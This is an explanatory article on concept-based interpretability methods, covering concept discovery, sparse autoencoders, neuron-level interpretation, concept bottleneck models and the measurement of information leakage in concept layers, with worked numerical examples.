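CRAFT draws a separate heatmap for each concept, so a user sees both what the network responded to and where. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The researchers called the two most influential concepts "dirt", which appeared on the ground, and "ski pants", which appeared on the astronaut's legs. People who shovel snow often wear ski pants, which makes the mistake understandable.

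The algorithm may not find the best factorisation, and the solution is generally not unique, so another run may produce somewhat different concepts.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

ACE and CRAFT represent each concept by a single direction. Suppose that in a layer with three units, a rabbit's ears produce the activations (4, 0, 0) and its face produces (0, 4, 0). If "rabbit" is the direction halfway between them, the closest we can get to the ears' activations is (2, 2, 0), which contains as much face as ears. With two directions, we can represent the ears, the face, or any mixture of the two.

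Multi-dimensional concept discovery (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) represents each concept as a subspace, which is the set of all points we can reach by adding up multiples of a few directions. One direction gives a line and two usually give a plane. The method groups activations that lie near the same subspace and calculates a few directions that span it. Anything that belongs to none of the concepts goes into a remainder. The concept parts and the remainder add up exactly to the original activations, so we can measure how much of a prediction the concepts leave unexplained.

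The method solved the problem of varied concepts, but its groups could be hard for people to recognise. In a 2025 version, Grobrügge and colleagues took the pieces from a general-purpose segmentation model that outlines whole objects and parts. They also masked the surroundings inside the network, so that the fill around a segment would disturb the activations less. This masking addresses the bias Fel and colleagues criticised in ACE.

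More recent work points to the same conclusion. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 podcast interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes subspaces that an algorithm found without labels. In one, a rabbit's ears and face lie in different places, and in another, the activations for a walking wolf move along with the animal. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where researchers at the AI company Anthropic publish, argues that most existing methods could adapt to such concepts with little change, as long as concepts still combine by addition.

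However, a subspace is harder to use in an explanation than a single direction. A position along a "striped" direction is one number, which measures how striped the input is, but a position in a three-dimensional subspace is three numbers, and each may need its own description.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT uses far fewer directions than the layer has units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain. Its full set of directions, called the dictionary, is much larger than the number of units in the layer, but only a few directions can be active for any one input.

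Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, give the standard form. With a for the activations, it is:

z = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

â = D z + b

The encoder E, together with the adjustments b and c, turns the activations into a long list of amounts z. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The columns of D are the directions in the dictionary, and â is the reconstruction, which should be close to a. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss:

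loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the amounts, and a larger λ more strongly discourages using many directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest amounts.

For example, a layer might have two units and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b = 0 and λ = 0.1. The activations are (3.1, 3.9). Using the third direction alone, with z = (0, 0, 5), gives the reconstruction 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the loss is 0.52. Using the first two directions, with z = (3.1, 3.9, 0), gives a perfect reconstruction but a penalty of 0.7, so the loss is 0.7. Training therefore favours the description with one active direction, even though it is slightly inaccurate.

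### Why language models made them popular

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) found the neuron to be an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons in a language model respond to inputs that seem unrelated instead of having the single meaning researchers had hoped for. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

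Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 blog post, uses three neurons to illustrate how pairs of neurons could represent concepts. The first and second together might represent "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". A set of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs. If networks represent concepts this way, a method that finds fewer concepts than neurons will miss most concepts.

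Sparse autoencoders suited this problem because they can learn a large dictionary without labelled examples or a way of cutting the input into pieces. Unlike CRAFT's factorisation, they also accept negative activations, which are common in language models. Once trained, an autoencoder analyses new text with a single quick calculation. Anthropic's 2023 paper applied the method to a one-layer model, and in 2024 Anthropic scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Researchers have since also used the discovered directions to change models, for instance by removing a direction to suppress a concept.

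### Different runs, different dictionaries

The concepts an autoencoder finds depend partly on the random numbers it starts from. Stępień and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same activations, with only the random start changed, produced substantially different dictionaries. For a dictionary of about 131,000 directions in the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the directions appeared in both runs. If the network contained one correct list of concepts and the method found it, the starting point shouldn't matter much.

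The concepts found also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small one may have a single direction for dogs, while a larger one may have separate directions for terriers and poodles. To test whether larger dictionaries get closer to basic units, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. A direction for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical set of units, meaning one that any good method would arrive at.

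The loss function for learning a dictionary rewards accurate reconstruction and few active directions. Neither term measures what the directions mean or how the network uses the activations, so two dictionaries that divide dogs differently can have nearly the same loss. Work on whether the directions form a sensible hierarchy has found related problems, such as a specific direction activating in place of a general one in some cases where the general one should apply.

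Unstable directions can still be meaningful. "Einstein" and "scientist" can both accurately describe part of the activations. But failing to find a direction for a concept is weak evidence that the network lacks it, because another run might have found one. Someone who wants to remove a concept also can't be sure that one direction contains all of it. Stępień and colleagues note that a concept may be split across several directions, mixed with other concepts, or missing altogether.

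Their solution is to give the autoencoder the class of each image during training, so that its directions line up with known classes. This helps people who know which concept they want to edit, but it gives up part of the original aim of finding concepts nobody had specified.

### A return to individual neurons

Network dissection had suggested that neurons are special, since far fewer concepts matched the axes after Bau and colleagues rotated them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons are understandable as they are and that researchers, including himself, had misread the best-known evidence for superposition.

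The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

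Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related things as it develops during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he considers each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

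These percentages are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. News reports have compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that an earlier project of his could interpret in 2023, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison using GPT-2 XL, the model from which the 1.7% came. With tools and criteria that have changed since 2023, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons.

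Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the broad conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. This is a serious objection, because almost any collection of inputs has something in common if the description is general enough. But the V shape also accounts for new cases, such as the pool table, and for the round shapes that inhibit the neuron, which counts in its favour.

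In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically on another Qwen model, which uses only some of its neurons for each piece of text. When they set the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier parts of the network activated a neuron and which later parts used its output. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some did have several.

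inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first of these tests on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The share of neurons a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Each neuron in a large model may be easy to understand, and a complete explanation of one prediction could still involve far too many of them for a person to read.

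Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached a similar conclusion about single neurons by looking at their effects. When a neuron in a language model is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the numbers that later layers receive. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, translated these vectors into the words they make more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not rule out a neuron contributing one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

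Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The model uses many neurons to recall a fact, but these mostly represent related concepts, so a person can still follow the process.

Neurons have a practical advantage over a learned dictionary because everyone who studies the same model has the same neurons, while separate training runs can produce different dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons give as sparse an account of how a language model computes an output as sparse autoencoder directions do.

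In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A supervised method still makes sense when someone already knows the concept and has examples of it.

Breaking a whole model down into understandable parts has meanwhile become less of a priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved towards work with more immediate use in safety, such as investigating why a model misbehaved.

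### Giving a direction a name

An algorithm returns a cluster, direction or neuron labeled with a number. To name it, people traditionally look at the inputs that match it most strongly. CRAFT shows the image crops with the largest amounts of a concept, and a person might notice that they all contain jeans. For a language model, researchers collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly.

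Nobody can do this by hand for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers now give the passages to a language model and ask it for a description. They can then test the description by having another model use it alone to predict where the neuron will be active.

The name given to a direction can be wrong because the examples that activate it most strongly are unrepresentative. Astral Codex Ten describes a direction that researchers had taken to mean "God". Such a direction might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. The name also depends on the collection the examples come from. One neuron was a "pool table" detector with one set of images and a "horse" detector with another.

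A name can also be at the wrong level of abstraction. "Cats and cars" describes many of the pictures that activate the InceptionV1 neuron, but it doesn't predict that the bullet train would activate it too. Cammarata found another neuron, in a recent language model, that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and to Bengali text. This looked like an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both.

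A name can also be too specific. Nothing in the calculation identifies the astronaut's trousers as "ski pants". The researchers took that name from the other crops with large amounts of the concept, and "thick light-coloured fabric" might fit as well. The explanation of the shovel prediction sounds convincing partly because of the name they chose.

Automatic tools can also miss patterns. One of Cammarata's neurons responds to the Titanic, and a naming tool reported that it had unrelated functions as well. In many of these cases, the next word was "boat", but the tool missed the connection because it used only the text before each activation.

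Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the word "John" more likely, both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about John the Evangelist. The automatic description, based on the inputs that activate the neuron, doesn't mention "John". Those inputs seem unrelated on their own, but the neuron's effect on the output makes its function obvious.

Success on a test is stronger evidence when the test is hard. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions written by AI agents to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but they only had to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text. The description "religion" could do well on that test even if the neuron responded only to "God".

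Their other tests are more demanding. In one, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. In another, they used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads. These results are good evidence that a description captures what activates a neuron, but the description could still omit what the neuron does next, as it did for the "John" neuron. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), reviewed by Stępień and colleagues, therefore also describe a direction by its effect on the output. They found that the two kinds of description complement each other.

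## How does a model that must reason through concepts work?

TCAV, network dissection and the discovery methods look for concepts in an already trained network. A concept bottleneck model has its concepts built in, and its last step receives only their predicted values. If it labels a photograph "crow", it computed that label from the concept values alone.

Koh and colleagues named the design in 2020, but they cite face and animal recognition systems from 2009 that already worked this way. Networks trained to predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate, and concept models got a reputation for sacrificing accuracy to be understandable.

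### Two steps and one loss

To turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept. They then train each unit to match the labels for its concept. In the notation used earlier, h turns a photograph x into activations, and a concept reader e turns the activations into concept values. A post-hoc method attaches e to the side of a finished network. In a bottleneck model, e is part of the path to the output:

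ĉ = e(h(x))

ŷ = p(ĉ)

The top line is the encoder, which predicts the concepts from the photograph. The label predictor p then predicts the species from those concepts. Hats mark predictions, while c and y are the correct concepts and species. Training requires both c and y for every photograph, but the trained model needs only the photograph.

The loss adds the error on the species to the errors on the concepts:

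loss = L(ŷ, y) + λ Σⱼ L(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

L measures how wrong a prediction is, and λ sets the weight given to the concepts. If λ is 0, the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer whose units can represent anything. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The sum for the birds has 112 terms, so even 0.01 gives the concepts considerable weight.

### Three ways to train it

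Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures that differ in what the label predictor receives while it learns. The x-ray error in the table is the root mean square error on a four-level scale (0 to 3) of arthritis severity.

| Training | What the label predictor learns from | Error on bird species | Error on x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Correct concept labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |
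| Sequential | Predictions of a finished encoder | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Predictions of an encoder that is still learning | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Independent training combines the encoder and the label predictor only after both are trained. The label predictor learns only from correct concept labels, so it isn't exposed to the encoder's mistakes during training. In sequential training, the label predictor can adapt to those mistakes. For example, if the encoder often misses hooked beaks, the label predictor can learn to rely less on that concept.

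Joint training minimises the full loss above, so errors in predicting the species also change the encoder. If a slightly different "black wings" value would help separate two species, training can move the value that way. This accounts for the lower error on birds, but it also encourages leakage.

Reasoning through concepts lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on birds, even with joint training, but did not lower it on x-rays. Accuracy probably held on x-rays because radiologists use the ten x-ray features to assign the grade, so the features contain most of the information the model needs. On x-rays, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

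Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case to see when concepts should help. All relationships are linear, and both the concepts and the output contain random noise. They compared the excess error of the two models, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible model. With a very large training set, the excess error of an independent bottleneck divided by that of an ordinary model is at most:

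((k/d) σ_y² + σ_c²) / (σ_y² + σ_c²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input features, and σ_y² and σ_c² are the amounts of noise in the output and the concepts. With ten concepts, 1,000 input features, an output noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the result is 0.11/1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concept noise is 10, the result is about 0.91 and the advantage almost disappears.

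Concepts can also help when the test photographs differ from the training photographs. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as forest paths, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of the test photographs, and the bottleneck models in 48 to 50%. Several species share a concept such as "black wings", so the encoder learned it from photographs with several backgrounds. The researchers warn that other concepts or changes might not give this advantage.

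### One prediction with three concepts

For the birds, Koh and colleagues used a linear label predictor. For each species, it multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results. The table shows an invented example with three concepts and two species.

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for crow | Adds to crow | Weight for frigatebird | Adds to frigatebird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
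| Black wings | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hooked beak | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Forked tail | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 2.2 | | 1.8 |

The model predicts a crow. If these are the only two species, converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way gives the crow 60%. The weighted values are the explanation. "Black wings" adds 1.8 more to the crow's score than to the frigatebird's, while the other two concepts favour the frigatebird.

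Suppose a birder looks at the photograph and sees that the beak is clearly hooked. An intervention replaces the 0.1 with 1 and repeats only the last step, without retraining the model. The crow's score becomes 2.7 − 2 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the frigatebird's becomes 0.9 + 3 + 0.6 = 4.5, which gives the frigatebird 98%. However, the value for "forked tail" stays at 0.3, even though a bird with black wings and a hooked beak is more likely to have a forked tail.

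Intervening on the real bird models is slightly more complicated because, in sequential and joint training, the label predictor receives raw scores instead of values between 0 and 1, so no obvious number means "present". Koh and colleagues set a concept that is present to the 95th percentile of its scores in the training data, and one that is absent to the 5th percentile. Joint training with values between 0 and 1 makes interventions simpler, but it raised the error on species from 19.9% to 22.4%. The researchers also change related concepts together, because a person who says that the wings are black also implies that they are not red.

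An intervention changes a number in the model, and its effect on the output doesn't predict what would happen if the world changed. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its estimate of the arthritis grade, even though reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis.

If the label predictor has several layers, as it did for the x-rays, a concept no longer has one fixed weight. Users can still change a concept and see how the output changes, but they can't read the explanation from a table like the one above.

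### When the concepts leave something out

A bottleneck can only be as accurate as its concepts allow. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. A concept set is complete if the photograph adds nothing about the label once the concepts are known:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

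I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and it is hard to foresee every concept a task will need.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of celebrity faces with six yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes. Six yes-or-no answers have only 64 combinations, so a label predictor that receives nothing else can predict at most 64 of the 256 classes.

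A hybrid model adds units without concept labels alongside the concept units, forming a side channel that can carry any information the concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that hybrids could match ordinary networks in accuracy, but that correcting their concepts had little effect. As Koh and colleagues had anticipated, this happens because changing the "hooked beak" value does not change any information the side channel also contains about the beak.

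Concept embedding models instead give each concept more room. The encoder produces two vectors for each concept, v₊ for when it is present and v₋ for when it is absent. From the two vectors, it also computes a probability q that the concept is present, and then mixes them:

v = q v₊ + (1 − q) v₋

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. If q is 0.1 for "hooked beak", the mixture is mostly v₋. A user who knows that the beak is hooked can set q to 1, which replaces the mixture with v₊. During training, the researchers make such corrections at random, with 25% probability for each concept, so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

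On the celebrity faces, this design was about 5% more accurate than an ordinary network. On one artificial task, it beat models with a single number per concept by up to 45%. But the explanation is less complete than it looks, because a user sees only q, while the label predictor receives vectors that can differ between two photographs with the same q. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the "white wings" vectors for birds of the same type lay close together, so the vectors also contained information about the species.

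### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Most datasets have no concept labels. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model, introduced by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, starts from a trained network and needs only a set of examples for each concept. It uses these to compute concept activation vectors, measures the network's activations along each vector, and trains a linear model to predict the label from these measurements. For a network that connects images with text, such as CLIP, the concept's name can replace the examples.

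The result is a new model, so its explanations describe the new label predictor, not the one it replaces. The new model can also be much less accurate. In a comparison in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024), a post-hoc model identified 58.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network. Some versions add a side channel to recover accuracy, but this has the same drawback as in other hybrids.

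Label-free models, introduced by Oikarinen and colleagues, also don't need examples labeled with concepts. They take their concepts from a language model and use CLIP's estimates in place of human labels. A new layer on top of the existing network learns to reproduce these estimates, and a linear label predictor learns to predict the classes from that layer's output.

In the comparison by Schrodi and colleagues, the label-free model was two to three percentage points less accurate than the original network. It reached 78.1% on ImageNet, compared with 80.9% for the original, and 74.4% on the bird dataset. But it used an average of 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts for each ImageNet prediction, too many for a person to read as an explanation.

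Schrodi and colleagues' model used an average of 21 concepts per ImageNet photograph and was slightly more accurate, at 79.0%. It gets its concepts by factorising the network's activations, as CRAFT does, and leaves out any that are only weakly present in the photograph. The drawback is that the concepts have no names.

A language model that has never seen the data may also suggest concepts that a photograph can't show. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the concepts for pictures of skin lesions.

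### Concepts taken from the network itself

De Santis and colleagues extract the concepts from the network itself. They train a sparse autoencoder on its activations and discard directions that are rarely active. For each remaining direction, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and proposes a name, which may not be the name of a class.

The researchers treat each name as only a hypothesis about what the autoencoder's direction means. Instead of using the directions themselves as the bottleneck, they have GPT-4.1 also label up to 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not, and train a new concept layer on these labels. This cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts they used for ImageNet.

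To compare models fairly, they limit the length of the explanations. For each photograph and class, they add up the sizes of the concepts' contributions, then count how many concepts it takes, starting with the largest, to reach 95% of the total. In the crow example, the contributions to the crow's score have sizes of 2.7, 0.3 and 0.2, totaling 3.2. The largest two make up 94%, so the count is three. The table shows the accuracy when the average count is five.

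| Dataset | Original network | Label-free model | Model by De Santis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.67% | 58.08% | 73.70% |
| Skin lesions | 79.37% | 61.44% | 72.75% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 62.20% | 72.18% |

The label-free model loses 14 to 19 points under this limit. The small gap in the earlier comparison therefore depended on that model's very long explanations. Taking the concepts from the network reduces the loss to 3 to 7 points.

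The short explanations also make some mistakes easy to follow. In one case, the model misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, mainly because of the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero produced the correct diagnosis. The explanation doesn't show why the model detected these nests, a limitation that De Santis and colleagues attribute to all bottleneck models.

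*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors in the same space. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts, and language models name them and remove those that are not visible or not relevant. An algorithm then picks concepts one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the reconstruction of the images' vectors. The model represents each image as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors and discards whatever the sum doesn't capture.

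A linear label predictor then computes the class score from the sum. If an image is represented as 0.6 × "black wings" + 0.3 × "hooked beak", its score is 0.6 times the score of the "black wings" vector plus 0.3 times that of the "hooked beak" vector, plus a constant. Readers can therefore see how much each concept contributes to the score.

The model's accuracy averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier that used the complete CLIP vectors. The model was slightly more accurate on birds, at 84.80% against 84.54%, and 1.8 points less accurate on skin tumours.

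The most recent of these methods, *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), is designed to use few concepts. It first trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the features of a frozen network. It then builds a bottleneck by adding one concept at a time from a sparse autoencoder. Each round finds the images where the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's, and the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. It then adds whichever concept active in those parts best accounts for the remaining difference. With one set of everyday objects, the 11th round added a toothed chain, which helped identify chainsaws, and the 15th added small spheres, which helped identify golf balls.

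The bottleneck can also stop before it has produced the full list of concepts. During training, the researchers repeatedly cut off the list at a random point, so the label predictor learned to work with any number of concepts. Two concepts were enough to identify a gorilla with over 90% confidence, while one photograph of a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95%.

On average across six image datasets, the bottleneck used 145 concepts and was 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher. With randomly chosen concepts, it needed 231 and was 2.1 points less accurate than the teacher. On news articles, it used about 94 concepts and came within 0.2 points of the teacher. Stammer and colleagues point out that the method rewards agreement with the teacher, not correctness, so if the teacher relies on a misleading background, the bottleneck probably will too.

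These gaps of less than half a point are smaller than those De Santis and colleagues report, but the tests were also easier. Neither study limited the explanations to about five concepts. Both compared the bottleneck with a simple classifier on frozen features, which might be less accurate than a network trained fully for the task.

### Language models with a concept layer

Early bottleneck models for text relied on querying a large language model about whether each concept applied to each text, which is impractical for a large dataset. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, calculate that 560,000 texts and 476 concepts would take over 266 million queries. They use ChatGPT only to generate the list of concepts, and then use a small model to measure how similar in meaning each concept is to each text. A concept layer on top of a language model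 learns to reproduce these similarities, and a linear predictor uses the layer's outputs to predict the label.

On four datasets, the resulting model was 0.9 to 5 points less accurate than the same language model without concepts. The researchers then corrected the similarities using the true class of each text. ChatGPT had listed the concepts separately for each class, so for a negative restaurant review they set the similarity to every concept on the positive list to zero. This almost closed the gap. Accuracy was 94.1% on film reviews and 98.1% on Yelp reviews, compared with 94.6% and 97.8% for the model without concepts.

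The corrected figures probably overstate how much the concepts contribute, so the uncorrected figures are a safer estimate. If "amazing flavors" can only be present in positive reviews, learning the concept is almost the same as learning which reviews are positive. De Santis and colleagues found this problem in VLG-CBM, an image model that assigns concepts to classes in a similar way. It could match an ordinary network even when random words replaced the concepts.

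When a label predictor uses only concepts, a concept can also be removed entirely. Sun and colleagues deleted "overpriced" from the Yelp model because people disagree about what is expensive, and the model's predictions for 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. According to another language model, 79% of these reviews complained about the price.

Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore add a side channel and try to keep the concepts out of it. They train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the side channel, while training the side channel to make the classifier's guesses uninformative. To test this, they set one concept, such as "sport", to a high value and checked whether the model wrote about sport. On news topics, this worked in 85% of cases, compared with 52% without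 the extra training. A linear classifier can only find information that a flat boundary separates, so the side channel may still contain the concepts in a more complicated form.

These models had very few concepts, such as four news topics. The quality of the text also suffered more than Sun and colleagues suggest. They measured it by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model. On Yelp reviews, perplexity was 13.0, about twice the ordinary model's 6.6, and it was also higher on two of the other three datasets. They consider differences of this size unimportant because clumsy text can score around 500.

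*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept layers at several points in a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead of just one near the output. The model learns these concepts during training, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a language model that had concepts built in throughout its training. According to the announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace each piece of text it generates to the input, to understandable concepts and to its training data. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

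*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the model's technical report, reports that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size. Those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, which may account for some of the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the concepts themselves reduce performance, or whether that reduction would grow or shrink in a much larger model.

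## Why does a concept layer carry more than its concepts?

In a concept bottleneck model, the label predictor receives only the concept values, so these values should fully explain the prediction. But each value is usually a decimal number, which can carry more information than the yes or no it stands for.

Suppose a model has to distinguish tigers from zebras, which are equally common in the data, and its only concept is "striped". Both animals are striped, so the true value is always 1, and a label predictor given that value could only guess. Now suppose the encoder outputs 0.90 for every tiger and 0.99 for every zebra. With a cut-off of 0.5, both outputs count as "striped", so the concept accuracy is 100%. But the label predictor can multiply the encoder's output by 100 and subtract 94.5, which gives −4.5 for tigers and 4.5 for zebras. Converted into probabilities, these scores give the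 correct animal about 99%, even though the explanation in both cases is "because it is striped".

### Counting the extra information

Mutual information lets us measure this leakage. It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a class that is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between the class Y and some value A is the amount of uncertainty that knowing A removes on average:

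I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

The true value of "striped" carries 0 bits about the class, while the model's score carries 1 bit, which is enough to remove all uncertainty. Scores in real models overlap more between classes. If 90% of zebras and 10% of tigers got 0.99 and the rest got 0.90, the score would carry about 0.53 bits.

The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scores of 0.990 and 0.991 would also carry 1 bit. Mutual information measures the information available in a score, but a particular label predictor may not use all of it.

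Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two forms of leakage. In concepts-task leakage (CTL), a concept's score tells us more about the label than its true value does. With cᵢ for the true value of concept i and ĉᵢ for its score, the measure is:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

For "striped", this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. A negative difference counts as 0, because it means the model learned the concept badly.

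In interconcept leakage (ICL), the scores of two concepts tell us more about each other than their true values do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Black wings and a black back often occur together, and subtracting the second term keeps this real connection from counting as leakage. But if wing colour and beak shape were unrelated in the data, and the "black wings" score still rose slightly whenever the beak was hooked, the measure would be above zero. Parisini and colleagues suggest that this redundancy can help a model when it predicts one of the concepts badly.

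*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) use a different measure, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information the scores add about the label when all the true concepts are known. This measure can disagree with CTL. If we add the concept "mane", which zebras have and tigers don't, the true concepts identify the animal, so the scores add nothing and I(y; ĉ | c) is 0. But the score for "striped" still separates the two animals, so its CTL is still 1. The explanation "because it is striped" is as misleading as before, but only CTL detects this.

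Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage either. Parisini and colleagues trained two models with 100% accuracy on both concepts and labels, but one leaked clearly more than the other. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) shows a model that supported its prediction of "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

### Why training favours leakage

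In joint training, leakage lowers the loss. For a concept that is present, the usual error is −ln of the predicted value. If the encoder gives both animals 0.99, the concept error is 0.010, but the label predictor can do no better than chance, which adds an error of ln 2 = 0.693. If the encoder instead gives tigers 0.90 and zebras 0.99, the average concept error rises to 0.058, but the label error falls to 0.011. With a λ of 1, the total loss is 0.703 without leakage and 0.069 with it.

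Giving the concepts more weight reduces leakage only up to a point. In this example, with λ above about 14, the concept penalty for the gap between 0.90 and 0.99 would outweigh its benefit to label prediction. But a gap between 0.98 and 0.99 adds only about a tenth as much concept error, and a label predictor with larger weights could still use it. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as they raised λ but levelled off before reaching zero. With λ above about 10, their models tended to learn the task badly or leak more again.

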